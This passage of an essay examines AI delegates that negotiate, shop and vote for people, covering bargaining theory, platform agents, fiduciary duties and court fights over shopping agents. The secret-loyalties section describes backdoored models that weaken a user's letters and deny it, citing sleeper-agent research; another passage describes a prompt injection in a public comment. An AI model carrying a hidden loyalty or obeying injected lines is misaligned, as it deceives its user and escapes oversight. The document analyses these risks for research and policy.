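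Krier has two further safeguards against people who keep asking too much. One charges a homeowner a regular percentage of whatever price she claims. At 2% a year, claiming an extra £9,000 costs her £180 annually. If a developer comes about once in 50 years, the higher claim also earns her £180 a year on average, so she gains nothing overall. But if she hears that a developer is coming, she can raise her price just beforehand.

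The other safeguard would make a group that blocks a project compensate everyone who loses out as a result, such as people who would have paid lower rent. This might well discourage exaggeration, but only by changing the starting rights, since homeowners would no longer be able to refuse a project without paying.

### Why faster messages are not enough

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a result that explains why the bargaining club fails. They studied one seller and one buyer who each know what an item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, so neither can be sure in advance that the buyer values it more than the seller does. No procedure can secure every worthwhile deal in this situation if both sides may walk away, both will misstate their values when it helps them, and nobody outside puts in money.

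Suppose an item could be worth anything from £0 to £100 to a buyer and to a seller, with every value equally likely. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Each wants to hold out for a slightly better price. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, a seller who would accept £40 asks for about £52, and a buyer who would pay £60 offers about £48. They don't trade, although a deal would have gained them £20 in total.

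The buyer and seller trade only if the buyer values the item at least £25 more than the seller does. On average this loses about 16% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure loses less in this case.

Large groups can do far worse, as George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990). Suppose a developer needs the consent of 1,000 residents. The least each would accept is between £0 and £40, with an average of £20, and the developer would pay up to £30 a head. The project is worthwhile, since it costs the residents about £20,000 and is worth £30,000 to the developer.

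But in such a large group, one person's figure has almost no effect on whether the deal goes ahead, so anyone paid according to her figure will name a high one. To get honest answers, the organisers must pay everyone about the same regardless of what they ask. The resident who needs £40 will then refuse unless everyone gets about £40, which comes to £40,000 in total. In conditions like these, the chance of a deal falls towards zero as the group grows.

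This is a serious problem for Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents. Their delegates can exchange prices in a second, but the prices are what economists call cheap talk, claims that anyone can freely make and nobody can check. Loyal delegates may even make the problem worse, because they will exaggerate for their principals whenever it helps them, probably more skilfully than the principals could and without embarrassment.

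Delegates could still achieve a lot where the parties have little private information. In a rent negotiation, both sides can look up what similar flats cost and how long they stood empty. The truck's delegate can use thousands of earlier trips to estimate what a household would accept. Also, the theorems apply only when everyone is free to refuse. A majority vote or a compulsory purchase avoids the problem by removing the individual veto, though some people then lose something against their will. That is one reason large groups often vote on matters that two neighbours could settle by agreement.

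### Mediators and secure contracts

Some deals fail because neither side dares to reveal what it wants, and a neutral mediator could help. In one design, each delegate reads its principal's documents, asks her about anything important that it is unsure of, and then talks to the mediator in confidence. The mediator, an AI system run by a trusted third party, looks for terms that both sides would like and suggests them without revealing what either delegate told it. The delegates then take the proposal back to their principals and explain the trade-offs.

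Suppose a tenant would gladly sign for three years if she could keep a dog, but thinks mentioning the dog would weaken her position. Her landlord would much rather accept a dog than have an empty flat, but doesn't want to admit it. The mediator can suggest a three-year lease that allows a dog before either has revealed anything to the other.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies even to a perfectly discreet mediator. If the tenant admits that she would pay £1,400, the mediator may propose a figure close to that, so she sometimes does better by hiding her limit. A good design can make lying rarely worthwhile, or make it hard to tell when lying would help. Current systems are also not secure enough for high-stakes negotiations, which is a reason to start with low-stakes ones, such as setting an office thermostat. A confidential mediator would be equally useful to companies that want to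 fix prices.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding some of the necessary technology. ARIA's programme plan *Scaling Trust* (2026), revised in February, aims to let agents make secure contracts with each other without going through a platform. It uses Krier's example of a fee for polluting vehicles. An agent would first turn its user's vague wishes into precise rules about what it may do and reveal. It would then agree on shared rules with the other side's agent, choose or write a protocol to enforce them, and report back to its user in a form she can verify. For instance, a borrower could show a lender her financial history and later receive cryptographic proof that the lender had deleted it.

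ARIA has committed nearly £50 million to the programme. The money pays for open-source tools, basic research and an Arena in which agents will compete to complete tasks while rival teams try to make them break their users' security rules. The organisers will score each agent on how much it gets done and how well it keeps to the rules. ARIA expects the Arena to open in early 2027. Until then, there is little evidence on how agents cope with such opponents.

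Cryptography can let an agent prove what a document contains without handing it over, or bind itself to a promise. But no document records how much a resident minds diesel fumes, so her delegate can still exaggerate how much she does. In the February revision of its research plan, ARIA dropped what it called AI game theory as a core part, though it still wants to know how well agents reason about incentives. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a small ARIA-funded project on whether agents that don't trust each other can design and follow rules.

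The agency leaves it to the AI industry to make agents capable and faithful to their users, and hopes to make progress on coordination even if the agents are neither. It also warns that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against humans.

### Deals with rulers

A court can enforce a contract between a resident and a delivery company, but the economist Daron Acemoglu has pointed out that nobody has the power to enforce a contract against a ruler. Suppose a ruler seizes so much of what people produce that they stop investing. Everyone would be richer if they paid him a fixed sum each year and he left the rest alone. But they expect him to seize their factories once they are built, so they don't build them. Faster negotiation does not help, because he still cannot make a promise they would believe.

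Krier accepts that this is difficult, but argues that delegates would leave a public record of what everything is worth, so theft and bribery would be easier to see and would lose a ruler more support. He also wants automated audits of public spending, and systems that look for corruption or regulators who have become too close to an industry.

These measures depend on someone being able to punish the leader. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, share Kulveit and colleagues' worry that obedient AI could replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse a leader's orders. The leader could also order that AI to stop the audits. Krier's answer is therefore most convincing in a country that already has independent courts, fair elections, and officials who would obey the courts even if the leader did not.

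### Giving everyone's delegate a vote

Elections give citizens power over rulers, but only a crude way to say what they want, because each voter has to choose between bundles of policies. She may like one party's plan for cheap medicines and another's for taxes, but she can't vote for both. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a remedy that the physicist César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 and called augmented democracy. Each citizen would have a software agent that learned her views and used them to judge individual proposals, so she could support one party's medicines plan and reject the same party's tax plan without studying either in detail.

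Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would extend this to direct democracy, with every citizen's delegate reading every bill and voting on it as the citizen would want. Citizens would decide how much freedom their delegates had and could vote themselves instead. Krier suggests that delegates could also pass a citizen's vote on certain subjects to someone she trusts. He would not let delegates micromanage nuclear safety or monetary policy, and he worries that people could use them to block even more building than they do now.

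Lavi answers several objections. Propaganda might sway millions of delegates at once, so she would make basic laws harder to change than ordinary ones and perhaps let citizens choose their delegates' sources of information. On privacy, she argues that people care less than they used to about keeping their politics secret, and may not need to once power is widely shared. This is her weakest answer, because a secret ballot also protects voters from employers, relatives and vote buyers. All of them would find it very useful to have the detailed record of a person's politics that a delegate creates by voting on every bill.

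Lavi is most troubled by the objection that the politicians who would have to set up the system would lose power by doing so. She compares developing the idea to Pascal's wager, because nobody will adopt a system that nobody has designed, and a small chance of adoption is better than none. Acemoglu's problem also arises here, since a government that promised to obey the delegates could later switch them off.

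If delegates can vote, richer citizens may buy better ones. A commenter on the post *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* proposed that the government run an equally powerful delegate for each citizen, adjusted to that citizen's values. The delegates would debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. The commenter thought this would be safe only if the government also banned private AI systems from competing freely, because otherwise the rich and the reckless would gain an advantage.

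Identical delegates would remove one source of inequality in the parliament, but they would give enormous power to whoever ran them. A government that hosted every delegate could read every citizen's political views and, with one update, change how all the delegates vote. The debate would also be too large for anyone to follow. If 40 million delegates contributed 100 words each, the record would run to 4 billion words. Some system would have to summarise it, and that system would be an obvious target for manipulation.

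Gudiño-Rosero studied attacks on AI-run deliberation, using opinions from a 2023 experiment in the UK. One kind of attack is prompt injection. For example, someone might end a comment on a transport plan with a line telling the model to report that most people agree with her. How well the attacks worked depended on the balance of opinion in the group and on the attacker's style of argument. He also tested a defence that looks for hidden instructions, reduces opinions to a structured form and trains the model to resist manipulation.

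### How well models predict a vote

A voting delegate has to know what its principal would choose. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, volunteers saw pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. The data covered 67 proposals and 8,719 choices by 267 people, about 33 each. The volunteers also gave details such as their age, education and political orientation.

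The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. They then described each of the other volunteers to the models and asked which proposal that person would pick. The best model, Llama 2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and the next three were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models also tended to beat a rule that assumed left-wing volunteers always preferred Lula's proposals and right-wing ones Bolsonaro's.

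This test only loosely resembles the work of a personal delegate, because the models predicted each person's choices from age, education and political orientation, without seeing any of that person's earlier choices. A delegate that had talked to its principal for a year might do much better, and newer models might too. Even so, a delegate with a 23% error rate would vote wrongly on 23 of every 100 bills.

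Some of those errors would cancel out across a population. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill and delegates misread 23% of people on each side. Recorded support is then about 51%, and the bill still passes. If delegates instead misread 27% of supporters and 19% of opponents, the overall error rate is still about 23%, but recorded support drops to 47% and the bill fails.

Gudiño and colleagues found that all six models predicted preferences more accurately for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. But when the researchers had answers from only a random sample of the 267 volunteers, adding a model's predictions improved their estimates of what the whole group wanted. That makes the method promising for surveys, where a government can treat the result as an estimate.

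Gudiño-Rosero later built digital versions of Swiss political parties from their members' parliamentary records, to see whether these covered more of the views inside a party than its official statements did. Neither study let a delegate cast a vote that counted. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, suggests that agents could inform legislators without voting. If a state planned to phase out petrol cars, each citizen's agent would estimate how the law would affect her family's finances and the local air. Legislators would then see under what conditions people would accept the law. The organisation is testing how well models predict the answers that thousands of people in 70 countries gave to its surveys. Its tests, like the Brazilian one, give the model a demographic profile, so they measure how well it predicts the views of a group.

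### Decisions that citizens should make themselves

Lazar and Cuéllar are hopeful about some political uses of AI agents, including helping citizens organise against a powerful company or defend their rights in court. Collective action takes a great deal of effort, and agents could do much of it. But even a perfectly accurate delegate would not satisfy Lazar and Cuéllar, because they think that treating democracy as a way to calculate what the electorate wants misunderstands its purpose.

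In their view, people often change their minds about what they want when they have to deal with each other. A homeowner who hears a tenant describe moving three times in four years may think differently about a new block of flats. This never happens if their delegates only find the compromise that best fits the views they already hold. Giving an excluded minority delegates instead of a real invitation to take part doesn't help much either, because part of the purpose of taking part is for other citizens to meet them.

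Lazar and Cuéllar also want procedures for collective decisions to be simple enough for the losers to understand. Anyone can follow a count of paper ballots. If 40 million neural networks reject a bill, a citizen who wanted it cannot check why, even if she can inspect every number inside them. So she has less reason to accept the result.

Existing democracies often fall short of this ideal too. Many citizens never attend a public meeting, and legislators vote on bills that few people have read. A delegate could improve on that without casting any votes. It could tell the tenant that a committee will discuss rent rules on Thursday, explain what the bill would change for her and help her write to her representative. She could then take part in decisions she now misses for lack of time. Lazar and Cuéllar's objections apply much more strongly to a delegate that votes on hundreds of bills a year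 and sends her a summary.

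## The case that the person, and not a platform, must control the delegate

Even a delegate that only advises the tenant chooses what to tell her. If it leaves out the committee hearing on rent rules, she will probably never find out about it. She also has little control over what shapes that choice, because the maker can change the model or its standing instructions overnight.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that people should control their own delegates, because delegates run by platform companies will end up serving those companies. Platform companies stand between people and what they want online, as Amazon does in shopping, Google in search and Meta in communication.

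According to Kapoor and colleagues, an intermediary can represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between two, as a matchmaker does. It can serve its principals or itself, and it can pass messages along unchanged or decide what the two sides are able to do. In their account, today's platforms go between buyers and sellers, take what they can from both and set the terms on which the two meet. eBay, for example, looks for users who try to swap contact details and stops them, which makes it harder to do the deal elsewhere.

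A platform agent is an AI agent that deals with the user, but a platform company controls it and uses it to serve the company's business. Kapoor and colleagues instead want "agent advocates", delegates that act only for the user. These would run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see and control what they did. Most real products will fall between the two.

They expect platform agents to win by default. Platform companies already have billions of users and records of how those users work, which help train agents. These companies have spent billions on AI and need a return. They can buy promising rivals or undercut them, and many people will choose an agent from a company they already use. Newer companies such as OpenAI are not much of an alternative, since they want to become platforms themselves. Muse's first weeks fit this prediction. *Meta and Amazon discuss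 ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts in October that he wanted to "create a large scale Muse network as quickly as possible".

### What a platform agent could do to its user

The first harm Kapoor and colleagues predict comes from surveillance. Targeted advertising relies on average responses, and most people ignore any particular advert. A platform agent would have as much information about its user as a close friend does. If the tenant's emails show she is dreading her move, the agent can recommend an expensive removal firm on the evening she is most likely to give in.

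A platform that controls a person's agent could also steer what she buys. People can sometimes get round a platform today, for example by booking a second stay directly with an Airbnb host. But someone who leaves her shopping to an agent stops looking at the alternatives, so she is less likely to notice if it favours the platform's own products or those of its advertisers. Leaving the platform also gets harder, because after three years the agent knows which landlords she has fallen out with and how she likes her letters worded, and a new one would have to learn all this again.

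The third harm concerns what people pay attention to. Someone who reads several websites comes across some variety by accident. An agent that reads them for her determines what she hears about and how it is phrased, and can express approval or disapproval of her tastes. Kapoor and colleagues think this could change what people believe and want.

Finally, a platform agent could enforce the company's rules before anyone breaks them. A website can delete a tenant's angry review of her landlord after she posts it, but an agent can refuse to write it. Training a model not to help criminals can also make it refuse to help critics, and most users have no way around that refusal.

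Kapoor and colleagues base these predictions on how platforms behave now, and don't test any of them in a working agent. The prediction about shopping is the best supported, because platforms already sell prominent placement in search results and favour their own goods. The prediction about beliefs is harder to assess, because people also change their minds for good reasons after talking to a well-informed assistant.

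### Three remedies and an awkward objection

Kapoor and colleagues would begin with models that no platform owns. If a delegate relies on a company's private model, the company can change or withdraw that model. With an openly published model, a small firm can build a delegate and keep it running whatever the original developer decides. The best open models still come from a few American and Chinese companies, and these companies' licences or governments may restrict how the models are used, so Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to fund public ones. They also want computing power to be affordable, because a good enough model may be too big for a home computer.

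The second remedy is a set of shared standards. A delegate would carry a credential listing what it can do and who is responsible for it. Open protocols would let delegates from different makers communicate. Clearinghouses, modelled on the systems that process card payments, would check credentials, watch for collusion or hidden instructions, and give users somewhere to complain.

The third is market regulation. Competition authorities could forbid platforms from blocking delegates on their websites, and perhaps require platforms to give authorised delegates a direct connection. Users would also have a right to take their data to another provider.

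Kapoor and colleagues consider the objection that platform agents may never matter much, because they could stay unreliable or because shops and news sites could block them. Products like Muse have weakened the first reason. Some blocking has happened, but a shop that blocks Meta's agent can block a user-controlled delegate just as easily.

Another objection is that user-controlled delegates aren't feasible. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system is loyal, and many earlier attempts to decentralise the internet failed. The firms that make such delegates also need money, so one that starts out serving its users may later sell their attention, as the platforms did.

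Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents make platforms easier to escape. A delegate could combine several social media feeds into one, or run a group chat for friends who use different messaging apps, so its user would not have to persuade everyone to move. A small company with a capable model could build this without a platform's cooperation. This might win the company customers, but it gives the company no reason to stay loyal to them. The right to leave is a better protection. If the tenant can move her delegate's memory to a competitor in an afternoon, a maker that betrays her will lose her as a customer, provided she finds out.

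Perplexity shows why the objection is serious. The AI company presents itself as a defender of users' right to choose their own AI, and is fighting Amazon in court over its shopping agent. In November 2026, two users of its web browser, Comet, sued it. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, they allege that Comet kept sending the company the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off its access to their browsing history. The court has not ruled, and the complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the data for advertising.

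Kapoor and colleagues also concede that user-controlled delegates would do nothing to stop fraud or the loss of jobs, and might embolden criminals.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and trustees know more than their clients and could profit by misleading them, so the law makes them fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests first. In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues proposed a similar standard for AI assistants. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises and discloses conflicts of interest and puts its user's interests first.

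Suppose the tenant asks her delegate to find contents insurance. One insurer charges £96 a year. Another charges £118 for identical cover and pays the delegate's maker £15 for each customer. A fiduciary duty would forbid the delegate from ranking the more expensive insurer higher because of the £15. It would also forbid the maker from passing her rent limit to the landlord's delegate, which matters if the same company makes both. The maker could still charge a monthly fee, and the delegate could still recommend the more expensive insurer because it settles claims faster and she cares about that.

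Aguirre and colleagues think that requiring companies only to disclose the commission isn't enough, because they will either bury the notice in terms that nobody reads or show so many notices that everybody clicks past them. They would first remove clear conflicts of interest, then make any that remain obvious to the user. They also want users or auditors to be able to see what the system is trying to achieve.

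In English law, an agent who takes a secret commission must generally hand it over to the principal, even if the deal was a good one. The tenant would only have to prove the £15 payment, which would leave a record. She would not need to show that it changed her delegate's ranking, which might be impossible.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, turns the fiduciary duty into a procedure for designers and auditors. They first establish the setting in which the system will work and who its principals are. They then assess what is in those people's best interests, and check that the system is loyal to those interests and takes proper care. Identifying the principal can be enough to show a user whether the system is meant to serve her. If a letting agency puts a friendly chatbot on its website, the chatbot's principal is probably the landlord,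 and a tenant who confides in it as if it acted for her is mistaken.

Legislators and regulators have been slower. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that guides investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Even that rule would have covered only financial firms, whereas a general-purpose delegate also deals with rent, medicine and votes.

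### Whom today's models obey

Without a general duty, AI companies set their own rules for whom a model obeys. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The December 2025 version puts root rules first, and no one outside OpenAI can override them. Below them are rules that OpenAI can adjust for particular products, then instructions from the developer (the business or programmer building on the model), then instructions from the user. Guidelines come last, as defaults that the developer or user can change.

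Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes a similar but not strict order of trust: Anthropic first, then the "operator" (the business customer), then the user. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats an employer, and follow its reasonable instructions without asking for reasons.

If a letting agency builds an assistant on Anthropic's or OpenAI's model and tells it to discuss only the agency's flats, the assistant will normally refuse to help a tenant find a cheaper flat elsewhere. Anthropic lets operators restrict Claude but not turn it against the user. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell the tenant what it can't help with, so that she can seek help elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI if she sincerely asks. It should also refuse to manipulate her against her interests or help the operator collect her data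 illegally. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue an agenda of their own by manipulating users or hiding relevant facts from them.

These protections are only a minimum, and a delegate needs to do much more for its principal. An assistant can respect all of them and still never tell the tenant that the flat next door is £100 cheaper. She does better if no business stands between her and the model. If she writes the operator's instructions herself, she is both operator and user, and only the model's maker has more authority over it than she does.

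The maker's rules can also limit what a delegate does to other people. When Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side, but not to represent that side's interests. If a tenant told such a delegate to invent a rival offer, it would not do so. Both companies can revise their rules, and neither can guarantee that training has made a model follow them.

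### Limits that nearly everyone accepts

Krier proposes three nested layers of control over a delegate's conduct. The law sets the outer limits, the provider adds its own rules, and the person decides the rest. The companies' own hierarchies differ mainly in adding a business customer above the user. Krier relies on competition to restrain the provider, since a person who dislikes one provider's rules can move to another. This works less well if, as Kapoor and colleagues fear, people find it harder to leave each year.

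Hardly anyone wants a delegate that would do whatever its principal asked. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse to help anyone with biological weapons. If a billion people have delegates and one in a million of those people would like to start an epidemic, that is a thousand people. If even one succeeded, a great many people who never agreed to the risk could die, and punishing the attacker afterwards would not save them.

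Smaller cases are harder. Aguirre and colleagues imagine someone rushing to hospital who asks her self-driving car to go five miles an hour over the speed limit. They think the car might remind her of the law and let her take responsibility. They also discuss a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised the same evening to his wife and to a visiting secretary-general, and his assistant responds by delaying the visitor's plane. They answer that a loyal assistant would consider other people because its user does, with some minimum level of consideration that the user could not switch off. They accept that bad people would still use loyal assistants for bad ends.

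Whoever can impose the block on weapons can usually impose other limits by the same means. A published rule that applies to everyone, like the weapons block, is much easier to justify than a private one that protects the maker from criticism or competition. Openly published models give users more control, but a user who can fine-tune a model to suit herself may also be able to train the weapons block out of it.

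### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT. Its head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, says the company puts user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers third, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He also says adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. In November, Monitorul de Galati's *ChatGPT introduce reclame în 44 de țări* reported that businesses in 44 countries could buy adverts through a partner, and that OpenAI promised to label them clearly.

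Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes how ChatGPT chooses adverts. A separate model reads the conversation for signs that the user might buy something, and writes search queries. The system uses these queries to find suitable adverts, filters and scores them, and holds an auction among those with the highest scores. Someone who asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand may see an advert for hiking shoes, though she never connected the two. If she has personalised adverts switched on, the model also draws on "nonsensitive information" from her past conversations, but advertisers see only totals.

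If OpenAI keeps its promise, the tenant's answers are as good as they would be without adverts. But she confides in one model while another selects adverts to show her, and she can't check that the two are kept separate. Advertising also gives OpenAI a reason to keep her talking. Separation will be harder to maintain once delegates do the shopping. If a delegate buys the hiking shoes itself, nobody sees the advert, so a seller would gain more by paying to influence the delegate's choice.

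Loyal assistants might also attract more customers. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic ran adverts that mocked advertising in chatbots. In one, a therapist breaks off to promote a dating site. AdExchanger reports that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. Aguirre and colleagues had predicted that loyal assistants would appeal to people in this way. However, almost any product gains customers after a memorable Super Bowl advert, so the figures don't show how many people would pay for loyalty.

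### Amazon against the shopping agents

Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real complaint was that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its adverts, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

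On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, as described in Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. The user's own browser connects to Amazon. The agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to click but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and the court held that the user was the one gaining access, because the agent was only her tool. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make ordinary customers criminals.

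The ruling is narrower than it may sound. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on the article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether this leaves Perplexity's users exposed to claims from Amazon. The court's reasoning also seems to favour a delegate that works through its user's own computer. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so a court might well decide that Meta, rather than the user, was accessing Amazon.

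On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the court something that its own servers contradicted. By 1 December the trial judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

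Amazon also blocked Muse in September after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the app, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords, while Meta says Muse can't see them. eBay has restricted some agents too. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, now blocks users' agents by default on new customers' pages that carry adverts, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

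Shops have legitimate reasons for caution, including fraud and careless software. But Herrera reports that advertising and search results are the main sticking points in talks between Amazon and Meta about ending the block. Amazon earns $68.6 billion from advertising. It also promotes its own assistant, whose American users spend 50% more per order than other customers, according to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*, though this may only be because bigger spenders are more likely to use it.

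Muse is a platform agent, so Amazon and Meta are largely fighting over which of them will stand between shoppers and shops. Amazon's chief executive has said that outside agents would have to offer "a fair exchange of value". If Meta agreed to show sponsored products in return for access, the shopper would regain access to the store, but through a less loyal agent and under a deal she had no part in. The rule Kapoor and colleagues want would stop platforms from blocking delegates, which would remove the need for such a deal.

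### Secret loyalties

Commissions and adverts leave contracts and invoices, but a secret loyalty may leave no such record. A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone with access to a model's training hides in it, so that the model serves that person against the user. An executive, a government or an employee acting alone could do this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry most about secret loyalties in the systems that run armies and governments. Secret loyalties in personal delegates could influence millions of people at once.

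Suppose a delegate behaves perfectly until the person it works for writes to a legislator about regulating the company that made it. It then makes her letter slightly less persuasive. She has no better version to compare it with, and any flaw she notices looks like an ordinary mistake. Testers could compare thousands of letters, but they would have to guess which subject to test. Asking the model would not help, because it could also have learned to deny weakening the letters.

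Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, showed that developers can train such a disposition into a model and may then struggle to remove it. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

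Experts with enough access can detect a model's hidden aims better than users can. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a user does, failed. Unlike the tenant, all four teams knew there was something to find. Outsiders can inspect the weights of an openly published model, but few developers also publish their training data.

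Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This protects against an executive who gives the model an order, but much less against one who can change how the model is trained. To guard against that, a company needs records of who changed the training and outside auditors who can read them.

### Letting outsiders retrain the models

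Greenblatt wants everyone to have a capable and loyal delegate, and he suggests a way to get one without relying on the goodwill of AI companies. Under what he calls mandatory interoperability, a law or industry norm would require these companies to let outsiders fine-tune their models and try to align them differently.

An outside firm could do much more than write a prompt. It could change all the model's weights through a controlled connection, choose what to reward in training, and add tools that read the model's internal activity. Inspectors would check that the company had not tampered with the service. Alternatively, the company would give the weights to secure third parties to run the service. Many firms could then compete to build the most loyal delegate from the same model.

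Under Greenblatt's scheme, the outside firms would never hold a copy of the weights. Once a company publishes weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the result in private. Under the scheme, the host could refuse to train a model to help with weapons, and the developer would still collect a fee each time someone used its model. Greenblatt hopes this would spread power in some of the ways that open models do, with fewer risks and less resistance from the companies.

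The host would need some freedom to refuse, and could abuse that freedom by calling a competitor's product unsafe. Outside training might also leave a secret loyalty in place, as safety training did in the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. Deeper access would, however, give auditors a better chance of finding it.

Commenters on Greenblatt's post doubted that the proposal addresses the source of concentrated power. If that power comes from owning the most capable models and the computers they run on, retraining a delegate leaves it with the same owners. The tenant's delegate might serve her faithfully in every negotiation, but she would still rent it from a company that could raise the price or keep a stronger model for its own use.

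## The case that delegates would not stop people losing power

Jan Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that people like the tenant could lose power even if they owned their delegates outright, the delegates ran on excellent models, and nobody could tamper with them. He explains why in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a short post of 4 June 2025 that partly responds to Greenblatt.

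Kulveit observes that people share the world with other things that pursue goals, mainly companies and states. For illustration, he supposes that people have 60% of all agency (roughly, the power to bring about what one wants) and that companies and states have 20% each. He then imagines that every person has a loyal delegate and asks whether companies and states get them too.

If only people had delegates, and these made each person twice as effective, people's share would rise from 60% to 75%. But companies and states would have to accept this, and Kulveit finds it strange to expect a delegate for oneself and none for the US government or the AI companies, which are spending enormous sums on the technology. If everyone gets delegates, the shares depend on who gains most. If people become twice as effective while companies and states become four times as effective, people's share falls from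 60% to about 43%, even though each person can do more than before.

Nobody can measure agency in this way, and the split hides a difficulty. One commenter on the post asked why companies, which belong to people, would do things that were catastrophic for their own shareholders. That could happen if managers, or the AI systems that replaced them, stopped answering to the owners, and Greenblatt hopes that the owners' delegates would notice in time. But a company can serve its shareholders perfectly in a country where most people own no shares. Greenblatt doubts that all humans would lose power but finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with most of it. Delegates that help owners control their companies do little to prevent that.

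### When money can buy better thinking

Anyone who sues a large company today will probably face better lawyers than her own. Kulveit argues that AI would widen this gap, which is limited for now because both sides rely on human brains. The company can hire more lawyers, but it can't hire one who is a hundred times cleverer than the best human. If a case depends on a single good idea, the person suing may think of it first. Once delegates do the thinking, the company can pay for a bigger model or run its model for longer on each question. Kulveit imagines his own delegate running on "o5-mini-cheap" and the company's on "o8-maxed", invented names in the style of OpenAI's models at the time, and he expects his to lose.

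A larger company can also justify spending more on bargaining. If a letting company with 40,000 flats can get an extra £10 a month for each, it earns another £4.8 million a year, so it could sensibly spend £1 million on a system that bargains slightly better. A single tenant has only £120 a year at stake, so spending more than that on resisting would leave her worse off. If a tactic works on her, the company can also use it on its other tenants.

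The effect of the extra spending is uncertain. If both sides can look up the rent of every similar flat, even a brilliant delegate may have little left to discover. Kulveit admits he is betting, and says researchers need a theory of how differences in thinking ability affect the bargains people reach. His research group began experiments in which AI systems negotiated with each other, but had to cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money.

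A stronger AI might also defeat a delegate by persuading it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined an ordinary person with a delegate based on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much stronger model. The commenter expected the delegate to be convinced of whatever the government wanted. It would then pass that view on to the person in good faith, so checking its loyalty would reveal nothing wrong.

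Kulveit thinks companies would gain more than people from the change even at equal prices, and writes that it would be easier to "upload Google, than to upload you". Human brains serve individuals well but companies poorly, because a company's knowledge is scattered among thousands of employees who forget things, misunderstand each other and wait for meetings. AI systems with a shared memory would remove most of these problems, but a single person has few of them to begin with.

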